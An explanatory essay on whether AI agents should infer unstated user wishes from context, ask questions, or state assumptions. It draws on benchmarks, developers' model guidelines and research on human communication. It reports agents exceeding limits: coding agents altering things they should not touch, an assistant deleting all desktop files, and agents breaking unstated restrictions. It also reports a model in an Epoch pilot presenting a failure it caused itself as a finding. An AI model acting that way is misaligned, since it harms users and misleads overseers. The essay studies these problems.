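# Inferring What Users Want from Context Instead of Asking Them

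## Requests that leave things unsaid, and three ways to fill the gaps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a set of files. People who give tasks to agents leave much of what they want unsaid. For example, a manager might type "send the client the updated deck" when the project folder holds several edited versions and the full deck includes slides on internal pricing. The manager has not said which file to send, who at the client's office should get it, or what to do about the pricing slides. On one view, a capable agent with enough access to the manager's records can work all of this out without asking, as an experienced employee would. Whether that is right depends partly on what kind of thing the manager left out.

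It also depends on the software around the model, which developers call the harness. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. The harness assembles the agent's context, which is everything the agent can consult besides the request, such as files, messages, calendars and past sessions. Context may include memory, which is information about a user that the system stored in one session and uses in later ones. *π-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for personal assistants, opens with a case close to the manager's. When a user asks for a client update deck, a strong assistant might reuse the format, metrics and terminology from a session three weeks earlier. The harness also determines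 whether the agent can ask the user questions.

### Ambiguity, omission, and what the gap is about

An underspecified request may be ambiguous, or it may omit something. "The updated deck" is ambiguous if two files could plausibly be called that. Either reading gives the agent a complete task, but the manager meant only one. The pricing slides are an omission because no word in the request could be read as referring to them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from well-specified tasks in a controlled way, makes the same distinction but uses "underspecification" only for omissions.

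The difference matters because ambiguity tends to be easier to notice. An agent that opens the folder and finds two candidate files can see that it might choose the wrong one, but an omitted limit may leave no sign. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, wrote one complete version and six degraded versions of each, and ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whatever the information was about. Pu and colleagues' results point the other way. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail sometimes let the agent notice the gap. The two findings are probably compatible, because a deletion is conspicuous if the agent cannot take its next step without the missing detail. In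 the pricing slides example, the agent can continue without it.

Gaps can also be about the goal, the inputs or the limits. A gap about the goal leaves the agent unsure what result would count as finished. The manager may want the client to approve the deck before a meeting, or only to have it on file, and the covering email should differ accordingly. A gap about inputs concerns the materials, here the right file and the right address. A gap about limits concerns what the agent may do, read or disclose, such as the pricing slides. One mistake can involve more than one gap. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a published statement of how its models should behave, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, which both misreads the goal and exceeds a limit.

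The effect of a gap depends on what is missing. When Huang and colleagues obscured the goal, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points compared with the fully specified version. When they obscured the inputs (which they call context), agents used about 66,600 more tokens per run, perhaps because they were locating and comparing candidate sources, but succeeded no more often. Obscuring the limits reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance with those limits by 73 points, a pattern that matches the deck example, where the email is sent with the pricing included. The 73-point drop is not an estimate for ordinary office work, because the experimenters had planted tools that broke the rules and held agents to restrictions that the degraded versions left unclear or unstated. Still, an agent can break a limit of this kind without any part of the task failing,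 so nothing in the task alerts it to the mistake.

### Why people speak this way

Underspecification is common in human language, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) is the classic account of how listeners cope with it. People expect one another to cooperate in conversation, which includes saying as much as its purpose requires and no more. A listener who assumes this can infer things that nobody said. Suppose a driver beside a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but his answer would be irrelevant unless he thought both might be true, so the driver takes him to mean this as well.

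According to Grice, the listener works out an implied meaning of this sort from the words and what they refer to, the expectation of cooperation, the context and background knowledge. The listener also assumes that all of this is available to both people, and that both know or assume so. This assumption matters a good deal for agents, because an agent can read a great many files, including some that the manager may have forgotten or may not know it can open. Such a file may still be evidence of what the manager wants, but the manager did not choose the words of the request with that file in mind.

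Grice's account fits "the updated deck" well but the pricing slides less well. The manager may expect the agent to understand that they must come out, or may have forgotten they are in the file. If the manager forgot, the agent has no intended meaning to infer, but the manager would still insist on removing the slides if the matter came up. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls such unstated standards "background desiderata" and says users might not mention them even when spelling out their final goals. Its example is a programmer who would not want the code moved to a different language.

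Implied meaning is also less firm than stated meaning. A speaker can cancel an implication by adding a clause. For example, the manager could add "with the pricing" without contradicting the original request.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain why people can be so brief. People rely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and take each other to share. Clark and Brennan argue that understanding can never be perfect, so people settle for understanding that is good enough for their current purposes. People also try to minimize their combined effort, and saying something rough and letting the other person help fix it often takes less effort than composing a flawless sentence alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe how this works when people refer to things. The speaker offers a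 simple noun phrase, and the listener either lets the conversation move on or helps repair the phrase until both accept it. For example, a colleague asks "Tuesday's?" and the manager nods to accept the phrase.

That easy repair makes brevity safe, but repair is harder in writing. Clark and Brennan explain that acknowledgements are hard to time, getting the other person's attention takes work, and changing speakers is slow enough that people try to do more within each turn. They were discussing email and keyboard conferencing between people, but an agent that works while the manager sits in a meeting is in much the same position. The manager still makes brief requests but no longer sees a nod in response. Silence doesn't replace the nod, because people ordinarily look for positive evidence that the other has understood, such as a reply that fits, and an agent that reports only "Sent" provides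 hardly any.

The two sides can also share less common ground than either supposes. Each brings their own presuppositions to a conversation, and these differ, though usually not too drastically, according to *Contributing to Discourse*. When a manager works with an agent that first opened the project folder this morning, there is less reason to expect their presuppositions to be that similar.

Writing down every requirement doesn't solve much. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models at the time followed stated requirements less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy dropping by as much as 19%. Today's models follow long instructions better, but the more basic problem is that a manager cannot list a requirement they haven't thought of.

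### Inferring, asking, and stating an assumption

An agent can fill a gap by contextual inference, working out the unstated requirement without asking the user. In the deck example, it might find that the manager's earlier emails to this client all carried decks without a pricing section, save a copy without those slides, and send that. It can also ask a clarifying question to settle what the request leaves open. It would tell the manager that the full deck includes internal pricing, ask whether the client should see it, and wait for an answer. The third option is to act on a stated assumption, choosing an interpretation and telling the manager, who can then object. The agent might write that it will send Tuesday's version at three o'clock with the pricing slides removed. If it tells the manager only as the email goes out, the manager can still send a missing slide later but can't take back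 one the client has already seen.

An agent can easily combine these responses, and might infer the file but ask about the slides. Developers' guidance leaves room for all three. Anthropic wants Claude to find the most plausible interpretation without making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity. OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline that joins two of the responses: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

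Models differ in how they fill the gaps. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each and used another model to label how each run went. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. *AgentHabit* gives the example of a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation around a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumed a car. This is a confident misreading, a wrong interpretation that the agent acts on without signalling any doubt. A user who sees only the result cannot tell it from a sound inference, because in both cases the agent simply carries out the task.

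Agents that can act seem inclined to do so without asking. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 2,208 instructions for maintaining software systems, nearly all of them vague to some degree about the action, its target or how far its effects would reach. In 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the model and harness, it changed something it should not have touched or did more than the task needed. They had switched off the step in which a person approves each action, so the agent's own judgement was the only check. Many real deployments keep that step, although the paper cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

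Experiments on asking need someone to answer the questions, and no real manager will sit through thousands of runs, so researchers use a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user built by Pu and colleagues knows the original task and the details they removed from it. It answers questions about those details and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. Such a user may be more patient and better informed than a real one. Song and colleagues tried to correct for this by drawing their simulated users' writing styles from real conversations, and human raters scored the results 4.55 out of 5 for naturalness. Neither design covers a manager who doesn't know the answer until someone asks.

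### Whether a gap can be filled, and whether to rely on the result

Pu and colleagues score each removable piece of a request on two scales, both running from 0 to 1. Criticality is whether the task would fail without it, and guessability is whether the agent could infer it from context. They then rank the pieces by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

A critical detail that nobody could guess scores 1. If the pricing slides are fully critical and half guessable, they score 0.5. A language model estimates these scores, so the researchers also ran agents on the degraded tasks. They made 233 variants of one set of simulated office tasks. Agents reliably inferred what was missing in 15 variants, failed every time in 146, and had mixed results across runs in 54. The other 18 had turned into different, valid tasks. The failure rate is high by design, because the method favours removing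 details that are important and hard to guess.

Models can fill other gaps without knowing anything about the user. Yang and colleagues tested older models on requirements that the prompt left out, and in 41.1% of cases the models still met them more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances. "Leave out internal pricing" is conditional because it matters only when the deck is going outside the company. The models had no files or history to consult, and these might well have helped.

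An agent may have enough context and general knowledge to fill a gap, but whether it should rely on its answer without checking is a separate question. The priority formula combines the two, so a detail that scores 1 for guessability gets zero priority however critical it is. That is reasonable if the guessability score is right. The 54 variants with mixed outcomes show how the score can mislead, since an agent could reach the right answer on one run and miss it on another with the same information. In the deck example, the folder and the old emails may make it likely that the pricing slides should come out. Whether that is likely enough to send the email unchecked also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the agent can't undo showing a client the internal prices.

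## The argument that a capable assistant can infer instead of asking

The case for not troubling the manager with questions starts from ordinary delegation and adds a claim about what AI models can do. It runs roughly like this:

1. People who delegate work leave much unsaid and rely on others to supply it.
2. The missing information usually exists in records that an agent could read.
3. A capable model can recover it from those records.
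4. Questions cost the user effort and often miss the point.
5. So agents should infer what users want instead of asking them.

This conclusion is strong because it rules out all clarifying questions. A more moderate conclusion from the same premises is that agents should ask fewer and better questions. In the deck example, the moderate conclusion lets the agent ask about the pricing slides instead of having to decide what to do with them alone.

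### The premises

People rely on others to fill in what they leave out, and some users leave out even the instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 gives the examples of users who paste in an error message, hoping for an explanation, or code and its failed tests, hoping for a fix. But Clark and Brennan's account implies that brevity is safe partly because the listener can ask, so the habit is a reason for asking as well as for inferring.

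The claim about records is plausible for office work, where people write a lot down. It also explains why *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) calls it "crazy" that Google did not lead the current wave of personal assistants, since Google probably already holds people's data. An agent with that access might find an old message in which the manager told someone to keep pricing away from clients. Still, people don't record everything they want. The manager may have settled the question in person, or may never have thought about it.

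Siegler writes that these assistants sometimes find him the emails that bear on a question in a thread, which would take him many minutes if he managed it at all. Finding facts in the records is one step short of inferring what the manager wants now from what the manager did before, and the records may support more than one answer. If three decks for this client left out pricing and a fourth included it, the manager may have included it by mistake, or may show prices whenever a contract is up for renewal. A better model would be better at spotting evidence for one explanation over the other, but it couldn't settle the question if the records contained no such evidence.

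Stopping to answer an agent's question disrupts a developer's work. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* contrasts models, which can save their place in milliseconds, with people, whose memory is slow and loses things. OpenAI adds that people who have to confirm many trivial actions may get used to confirming everything, in which case the questions stop working as a check. The high approval rate that Anthropic reported for permission prompts is at least consistent with this. Agents also tend to ask about the wrong things, and in experiments few of their questions concern what the user omitted. But that is mainly a reason for agents to ask better questions. Wrong guesses also create work for the user, who has to notice the mistake, work out what the agent assumed and get the work redone.

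### From fewer questions to none

These premises support the moderate conclusion much better than the strong one, because the information is usually available but sometimes missing, and questions often miss the point but are sometimes useful. The conclusion that an assistant should never ask also requires that inference almost never fails, or that its failures always do less harm than asking would. The second assumption might hold when the assistant is choosing between two versions of a deck that differ by a typo, but not when the wrong choice would show a client the internal prices.

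Even if the agent could predict the manager's answer every time, the manager might still want to make the decision. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" in the version of the Model Spec it published in October 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI grants that a model that follows instructions only literally wastes its abilities in exactly the cases the user didn't foresee. It therefore wants the model to raise considerations, such as that the user might regret sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Read strictly, that rules out the strong conclusion for anything the user would regard as a decision, however good the predictions get. It has less force for details the manager would happily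 leave to anyone competent, such as which folder to look in first.

It is hard to find a developer who holds the strong conclusion about today's agents. Google Labs comes closest, but only in theory. It notes that agents that watch for events in the background have still needed people to clarify things and give permission, and suggests that superintelligence could remove that need, "but we're not there".

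For now, Google Labs wants an agent to weigh how disruptive an interruption would be, given what the person is doing, against its expected benefit. The agent can then notify the person of something important, such as code that is about to go live, or ask a question if it is uncertain what the person intends. It can also prepare a draft for later if the work is clear and not urgent, or stay silent if the person is busy or the matter is minor. Under this approach, the manager's agent would probably draft the covering email silently but interrupt the manager about the slides. An agent that stays silent may still be working and making assumptions.

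Will Depue, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, asked in July 2026 for an assistant that would read all of his data. He also offered to answer a hundred questions, so he wasn't asking for inference alone. His answers could cover things that his data leaves out. A long interview at the start may also be easier to bear than the same hundred questions scattered over a month, and people who complain about agents' questions may often be objecting to the timing.

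### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's guidance puts inference first and keeps questions in reserve. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should try to fill gaps from context or from trusted outside sources, and turn to the user only if it is still uncertain. It should weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. OpenAI's examples show how it expects the weighing to come out:

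- A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants". If the model's memory includes the fact that the user is a fan of the San Francisco Giants, it can answer for that team. Without that memory, OpenAI counts the same answer as a violation, and one acceptable reply is to ask which of three teams the user means.
- A user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one.
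- A user wants help with a Valentine's card for her or his husband. The model should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card would hardly help.

The Giants example illustrates the argument for inference, since one stored fact makes the question unnecessary. A wrong guess would also be easy to correct, because a San Francisco fan who meant the New York football team can say so in a few words.

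Mistakes do more harm once the model can act. OpenAI says the model should announce actions that a request logically requires but need not pause for them, and should get confirmation for actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model sends back a plan with non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether to go ahead. The user had mentioned neither a budget nor non-stop flights. The model states these assumptions in one message instead of asking a string of separate questions.

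OpenAI does tell models not to ask in one setting: when a program will consume the output, the model should proceed despite some ambiguity. If a developer asks a model to translate Python code into JavaScript and return only the code, OpenAI treats a question about where the code will run as a violation. The reason is presumably practical, since the program would receive a question where it expects code. The rule doesn't show that the model can be sure of the answer.

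OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", describes how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

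According to Mowshowitz, under the new pages, models should adjust to a user's history but should not generalize too far from it, override details of the request or reveal private information. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who confides a pregnancy in one chat and later asks ChatGPT for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT must not mention the pregnancy in that message.

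Mowshowitz also reports that models should, where possible, work what they know into a reply silently or naturally. This makes conversation smoother, but it is hard to reconcile with stating assumptions, because a user who can't tell that an old chat shaped the answer has no obvious reason to correct it.

He judges the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so models are probably still meant to infer first and ask second. Either way, the Spec is a statement of aims, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

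Anthropic asks Claude to interpret what a user wants "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. On long tasks, Anthropic accepts that stopping for an answer can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and reversible. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. OpenAI's 2025 guidance similarly says that a model should ask and carry on with preliminary work at the same time when it can. This weakens the complaint about effort somewhat, because a question that doesn't hold up the work takes only the time needed to answer it. The manager's agent could prepare both versions of the deck while it waits to hear about pricing.

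### What the makers of personal assistants claim

Companies that sell personal assistants talk more about what their products do unprompted than about what they ask users. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" in every part of life, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September. The company designed it to be more proactive and run longer than typical chatbots, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

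Meta's claims about Muse match the premises about records and capability fairly closely. According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*, Muse can access a person's email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps, and Meta says it can send emails, book travel, sell a car or lower a bill. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that it can remember earlier conversations and use them to make unprompted suggestions.

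Muse still needs the user's input. Users choose which apps it connects to and how proactive it should be. It must also come back to them for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or completing a transaction, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026).

An approval step differs from a clarifying question, though, because it comes after the agent has decided what to do. The user can catch a misreading at that point only if it is visible in what the agent shows. A manager asked to approve sending the deck to the client may well do so without opening the attachment.

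Siegler, who has tested the assistants Muse and OpenAI's Dots, says products of this kind monitor a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to nudge the person about, and sometimes suggest actions. He thinks proactivity will make them succeed where earlier products failed. He also calls permission "key", although he expects people to trust agents with certain background tasks and says many early adopters already do.

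Most of his examples are very different from the pricing slides. In one, the agent reminds him to answer a message by the deadline stated in it. The agent needs to infer very little about what he wants, because the message gives the deadline and he can ignore the reminder if it's unwelcome. Success at tasks like this is good evidence that people like proactive assistants, but weak evidence that the assistants can fill the gaps in a request and act on the result.

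OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 as delivering what users ask for with "less back and forth". Part of this reduction comes from a plan that the model can show at the start, so the user can redirect it while it works. This is a moderate approach, since the user still corrects the model but doesn't have to wait for it to ask. However, the user has to be watching, and a manager who has gone into a meeting will see the plan only when the work is finished.

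## How experienced employees learn what is wanted

People who think an agent shouldn't need to ask usually compare it to an experienced employee. Someone who has worked for the manager for five years would probably take the pricing slides out of the client's deck without asking, but they were new once and had to find out about the pricing. Organisational researchers have studied for decades how newcomers learn such things, and newcomers ask a lot of questions.

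### Watching and asking

*Feedback as an individual resource* (Ashford and Cummings, 1983) distinguishes two ways employees find out how they are doing. In monitoring, they draw conclusions from what happens around them, such as how people react to their work. In inquiry, they ask someone directly. Monitoring is close to contextual inference. A new employee who notices that the last three decks went out without prices, and concludes that this is the rule, is reasoning much as an agent would from the project folder.

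An employee who monitors may misread what they see, and one who asks may look incompetent. Ashford and Cummings suggested that people ask less when asking would damage their image. This complicates the analogy, because an employee may not ask for fear of embarrassment rather than because they know what is wanted. An agent shouldn't copy an employee who guesses about the slides to avoid looking foolish. It has no career to protect, so the burden of its questions falls almost entirely on the user.

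Miller and Jablin (1991), in *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry*, proposed a longer list of tactics for newcomers. Miller later tested a version of it in *An experimental study of newcomers' information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* and found five tactics: asking openly, hinting, asking a third party, observing, and testing limits by doing something to see how people would react. Newcomers' choice depended on the kind of information, whom they would get it from, the social risk of seeking it, and the department they worked in. An agent can't safely copy all of these tactics. A new employee can test a limit by leaving ten minutes early, but to test the limit on pricing, an agent would have to show the client the prices.

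The best evidence on how newcomers seek different kinds of information is Morrison's (1993) *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, which surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They sought technical information mainly by asking, and other kinds of information mainly by observing.

That is mixed evidence for the view that agents don't need to ask. People seem to learn a good deal of what is expected of them by watching. But the accountants still asked for technical information, which one would most expect to find in a manual. Perhaps asking a colleague was much faster than looking it up. If so, an agent that reads much faster than a person has less reason to ask. The surveys covered how newcomers looked for information, so they don't show how often those who watched drew the wrong conclusion.

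It is somewhat unclear whether seeking information helps newcomers. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007) combined 70 samples of newcomers to test a model in which it helps, partly by making their role clearer and helping colleagues accept them. But *Information-seeking behaviour*, a study of how people enter organisations, describes the role of information seeking as still ambiguous after more than three decades of research.

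Experience seems to change how people read signals. Ashford found that managers considered cues from the company and their supervisors most important, whatever their level of experience. With experience, though, they appeared to learn to give negative feedback more weight than positive, especially when it came from superiors. They also appeared to learn to judge negative messages from peers by what the peers did rather than what they said. An experienced employee might therefore remember one sharp remark about a leaked price better than a dozen thank-you notes. An agent that relied on the most common pattern in the files could easily give the thank-you notes more weight, because the remark was made only once and may have been spoken rather than written down.

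### Knowledge that never reaches the records

Some of what the employee knows is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but usually can't say how they recognise it. Similarly, a manager may see at once that a covering email is too stiff for this client without being able to state a rule that would have prevented it.

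This kind of knowledge goes unrecorded because nobody knows how to write it down. Other knowledge may go unrecorded because everyone in the meeting already knew it, or because the manager preferred not to put it in an email. Records also tend to preserve what people decided better than why. The folder contains the last deck sent out, but probably not the conversation in which the manager decided to drop the prices. That conversation might show whether the decision was meant to apply again.

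*Newcomer information seeking*, a review with almost the same title as Morrison's paper, describes newcomers as learning from textual, social and bodily sources. An agent gets mostly the textual ones. Meeting transcripts would add some of what people say to each other, but not bodily cues such as a manager wincing at a slide.

Still, an agent can learn some tacit knowledge from work that people have already done. A manager who can't describe the right tone for a client may have written hundreds of emails in it, and language models are good at imitating patterns that nobody has described. With those emails, an agent might reproduce the tone better than a new employee with a style guide. Tacit knowledge is harder to learn when it doesn't show up in anything the agent can read, and the agent may then have no way of knowing that anything is missing.

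### Why familiarity breeds overconfidence

People who know each other well understand each other less well than they think. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, had one student direct another to move objects around a four-by-four grid. The listener knew that the director couldn't see into five of the slots. When the director asked for "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, the listener might also see a toy mouse in one of the hidden slots, and had to remember that the director couldn't have meant the toy.

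Listeners glanced at the hidden object about equally often whether the director was a friend or a stranger (63% and 65%). But with a friend they were slower to correct themselves and moved the wrong object more often (24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger). Savitsky and colleagues think people start from their own point of view with everyone, but work harder to correct for it with strangers because they expect a stranger's view to differ.

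Two further experiments tested speakers, using 30 pairs of students who knew each other well and 24 couples married for an average of 14.4 years. A speaker read out ambiguous phrases such as "What have you been up to?", trying to convey one of four listed meanings to their partner and two strangers. Speakers expected their partners to do much better than the strangers, but the students' partners did only marginally better, and the difference between spouses and strangers was not statistically significant.

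The married couples also rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Listeners averaged 6.17 when the speaker was their spouse and 5.18 when it was a stranger, but their confidence was unrelated to how many phrases they got right. If this carries over to work, an employee's confidence about what the manager means is weak evidence that the employee is right.

The finding may not carry over fully. The researchers chose phrases that were hard to interpret, and nobody got feedback or could ask what a phrase meant. Savitsky and colleagues also suggest that people who know each other within a narrow domain, such as a chef and a sous-chef, may communicate better inside it. Problems arise when they assume that this understanding extends to something new. An employee who has prepared forty quarterly decks for one client is in much the same position as the sous-chef, but no longer is when the manager first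 wants a deck for the client's lawyers, even if the manager words the request the same way.

The person giving the instructions can make the same mistake. Keysar told Live Science, in *Study*, that people get so used to talking to those who share their information that they present new information as if the other person already knew it. A manager who has received good decks from an agent for six months may well write shorter requests, even on the day the client's contract is up for renewal and the prices should stay in the deck.

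Email has a similar problem. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they communicate by email. The last two suggested that this happens because people find it hard to set aside their own perspective. Someone who types a sarcastic line "hears" the sarcasm and doesn't realise that the reader may miss it. Likewise, a manager who types "the updated deck" already has Tuesday's version in mind, so the phrase doesn't look ambiguous to them.

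Shared vocabulary can add to the illusion. Research summarised on the University of Chicago's *All research* page found that people listening to a language closely related to their own overestimated how well they understood the speaker's intention as much as native speakers did. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between the languages. A manager reading an agent's report in the team's own jargon might make a similar mistake by assuming that the agent agrees with them about the task.

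These findings are all about people. Savitsky and colleagues' explanation, that listeners relax with friends, doesn't obviously apply to a language model. But it applies to the manager, whether they are talking to a person or a model, and an agent that sounds like a trusted colleague may encourage the manager to relax.

### How an agent's position differs from an employee's

If anything, the analogy with experienced employees understates how well agents can read and recall. An agent can read years of correspondence in the time an employee takes to find the right folder. It can look up every deck the client has received, while the employee might remember two or three. This advantage depends on what the records contain and on whether the harness gives the agent the right parts of them. Agents' memory can also fail in ways that an employee's doesn't.

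Employees have an advantage over agents in learning from mistakes. An employee who sends out the prices will probably hear about it that afternoon and remember it for years. An agent's user may fix the problem and say nothing. Even an explicit correction only helps if the system stores it and retrieves it next time.

Models may also be poor at working out lessons for themselves. The research group Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and saw little evidence that they learned from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, July 2026). That is a much harder test than following a stored note that says "no prices for this client". The result matters more for the unwritten lessons that an experienced employee is supposed to have picked up.

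An employee can also ask someone other than the manager. A colleague may know that a particular client is never shown prices, and asking takes none of the manager's time. People who admire an employee for never needing to ask may not know about the questions the employee asked others. An agent could also message colleagues if its harness allowed it, but a question about pricing reveals something about the deal to the colleague, and a busy team might not welcome questions from everybody's agents.

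Accountability is harder to compare. If the employee shows the client the internal prices, they may have to apologise and could lose the manager's trust or even their job, which is a good reason to check when in doubt. The agent faces none of these consequences, and the manager has to explain the mistake to the client. Developers can train an agent to be cautious without threatening it, so a lack of accountability needn't make it careless. Accountability can also discourage some employees from asking, because they fear looking incompetent. But a manager may trust an employee who doesn't ask questions partly because the employee has something to lose, and that reason doesn't apply to an agent.

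### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new hire (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece. The researchers had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step.

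Epoch tested six models on its work again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

The October failures are more informative about the analogy than the scores. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worse on open-ended ones, including picking up patterns from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a new graphic. The model produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The style was there in the examples, so more access to records might not have helped much. An earlier generation of models had shown a related weakness. Transformer reported in *AI models are getting really good at things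 you do at work* that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to succeed when a task came with all its context.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra also set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A better record of Epoch's preferences probably wouldn't have prevented this failure, because it had little to do with guessing what anyone wanted.

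The test doesn't isolate contextual inference, because a low score can reflect poor judgement or skill as well as a misunderstanding of the task. The models also had roughly a new hire's context but had to meet the standard of established staff, whereas a real new hire could have asked colleagues and revised the work. Since the models had no human help, the October results can't show how many failures a question or two would have prevented.

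### Whether experienced staff ask less

Experienced employees probably ask fewer questions about routine work, and the analogy with an agent is strongest there. If a client has received the same kind of deck every quarter, an agent with access to the records can learn the pattern as the employee did, and probably faster. The analogy is weaker when the employee learned from conversations, reactions and corrections that the agent never had access to. It is also weaker in new situations, where even the employee is likely to be overconfident.

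None of these studies counted the questions experienced employees ask, so the claim that they hardly ask any is mostly an impression. They may ask differently, though. Savitsky and colleagues point out that closeness may make people more comfortable asking for clarification. An experienced employee also knows enough to ask a narrower question. A newcomer might ask the manager what should go in the deck, while someone with five years' experience would ask, "Should I leave prices out as usual, or do they need them for the renewal?" The manager can answer that in a word. An agent that had read the old decks and noticed the renewal date could ask the same question.

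## How a goal is inferred from evidence, and why evidence can leave it open

An agent that works out what the manager wants is reasoning backwards, from what the manager wrote and did to a goal that would explain it. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to do this:

P(goal | request, context) ∝ P(request, context | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent read anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a manager with that goal would have typed this request and left these records. The agent multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

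### The deck in numbers

Suppose the agent considers only two readings, "full deck" and "deck without pricing", and starts at even odds. It then finds a message from the manager asking a colleague to keep this client's attention on the product. The manager might send this message in either case, but is four times as likely to if they want the pricing left out. The odds of "deck without pricing" become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A second message of equal weight raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

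The second step is valid only if the messages are independent, meaning that for a given goal, the existence of one doesn't make the other more likely. If the second message is just a colleague forwarding the first, the probability should stay at 0.80. An agent that multiplied by four again would count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. Copies are common in offices, where people quote earlier emails in replies and restate them in meeting notes. The agent's own memory may also contain a summary of the message it has just read.

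Many messages are neither copies nor fully independent, like two emails the manager wrote after the same meeting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula from earlier work for one such case. If the sources' errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Two messages correlated at 0.5 are worth 1.33 messages, which as a rough guide would put the probability for the deck at 0.86.

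Shao and colleagues also tested how well current models handle this. In each test case, two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source were correlated, so that three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3, 1.7, 1.27, or 1 independent reports. Four models estimated the probability of the hidden fact, with and without an instruction to count each source only once.

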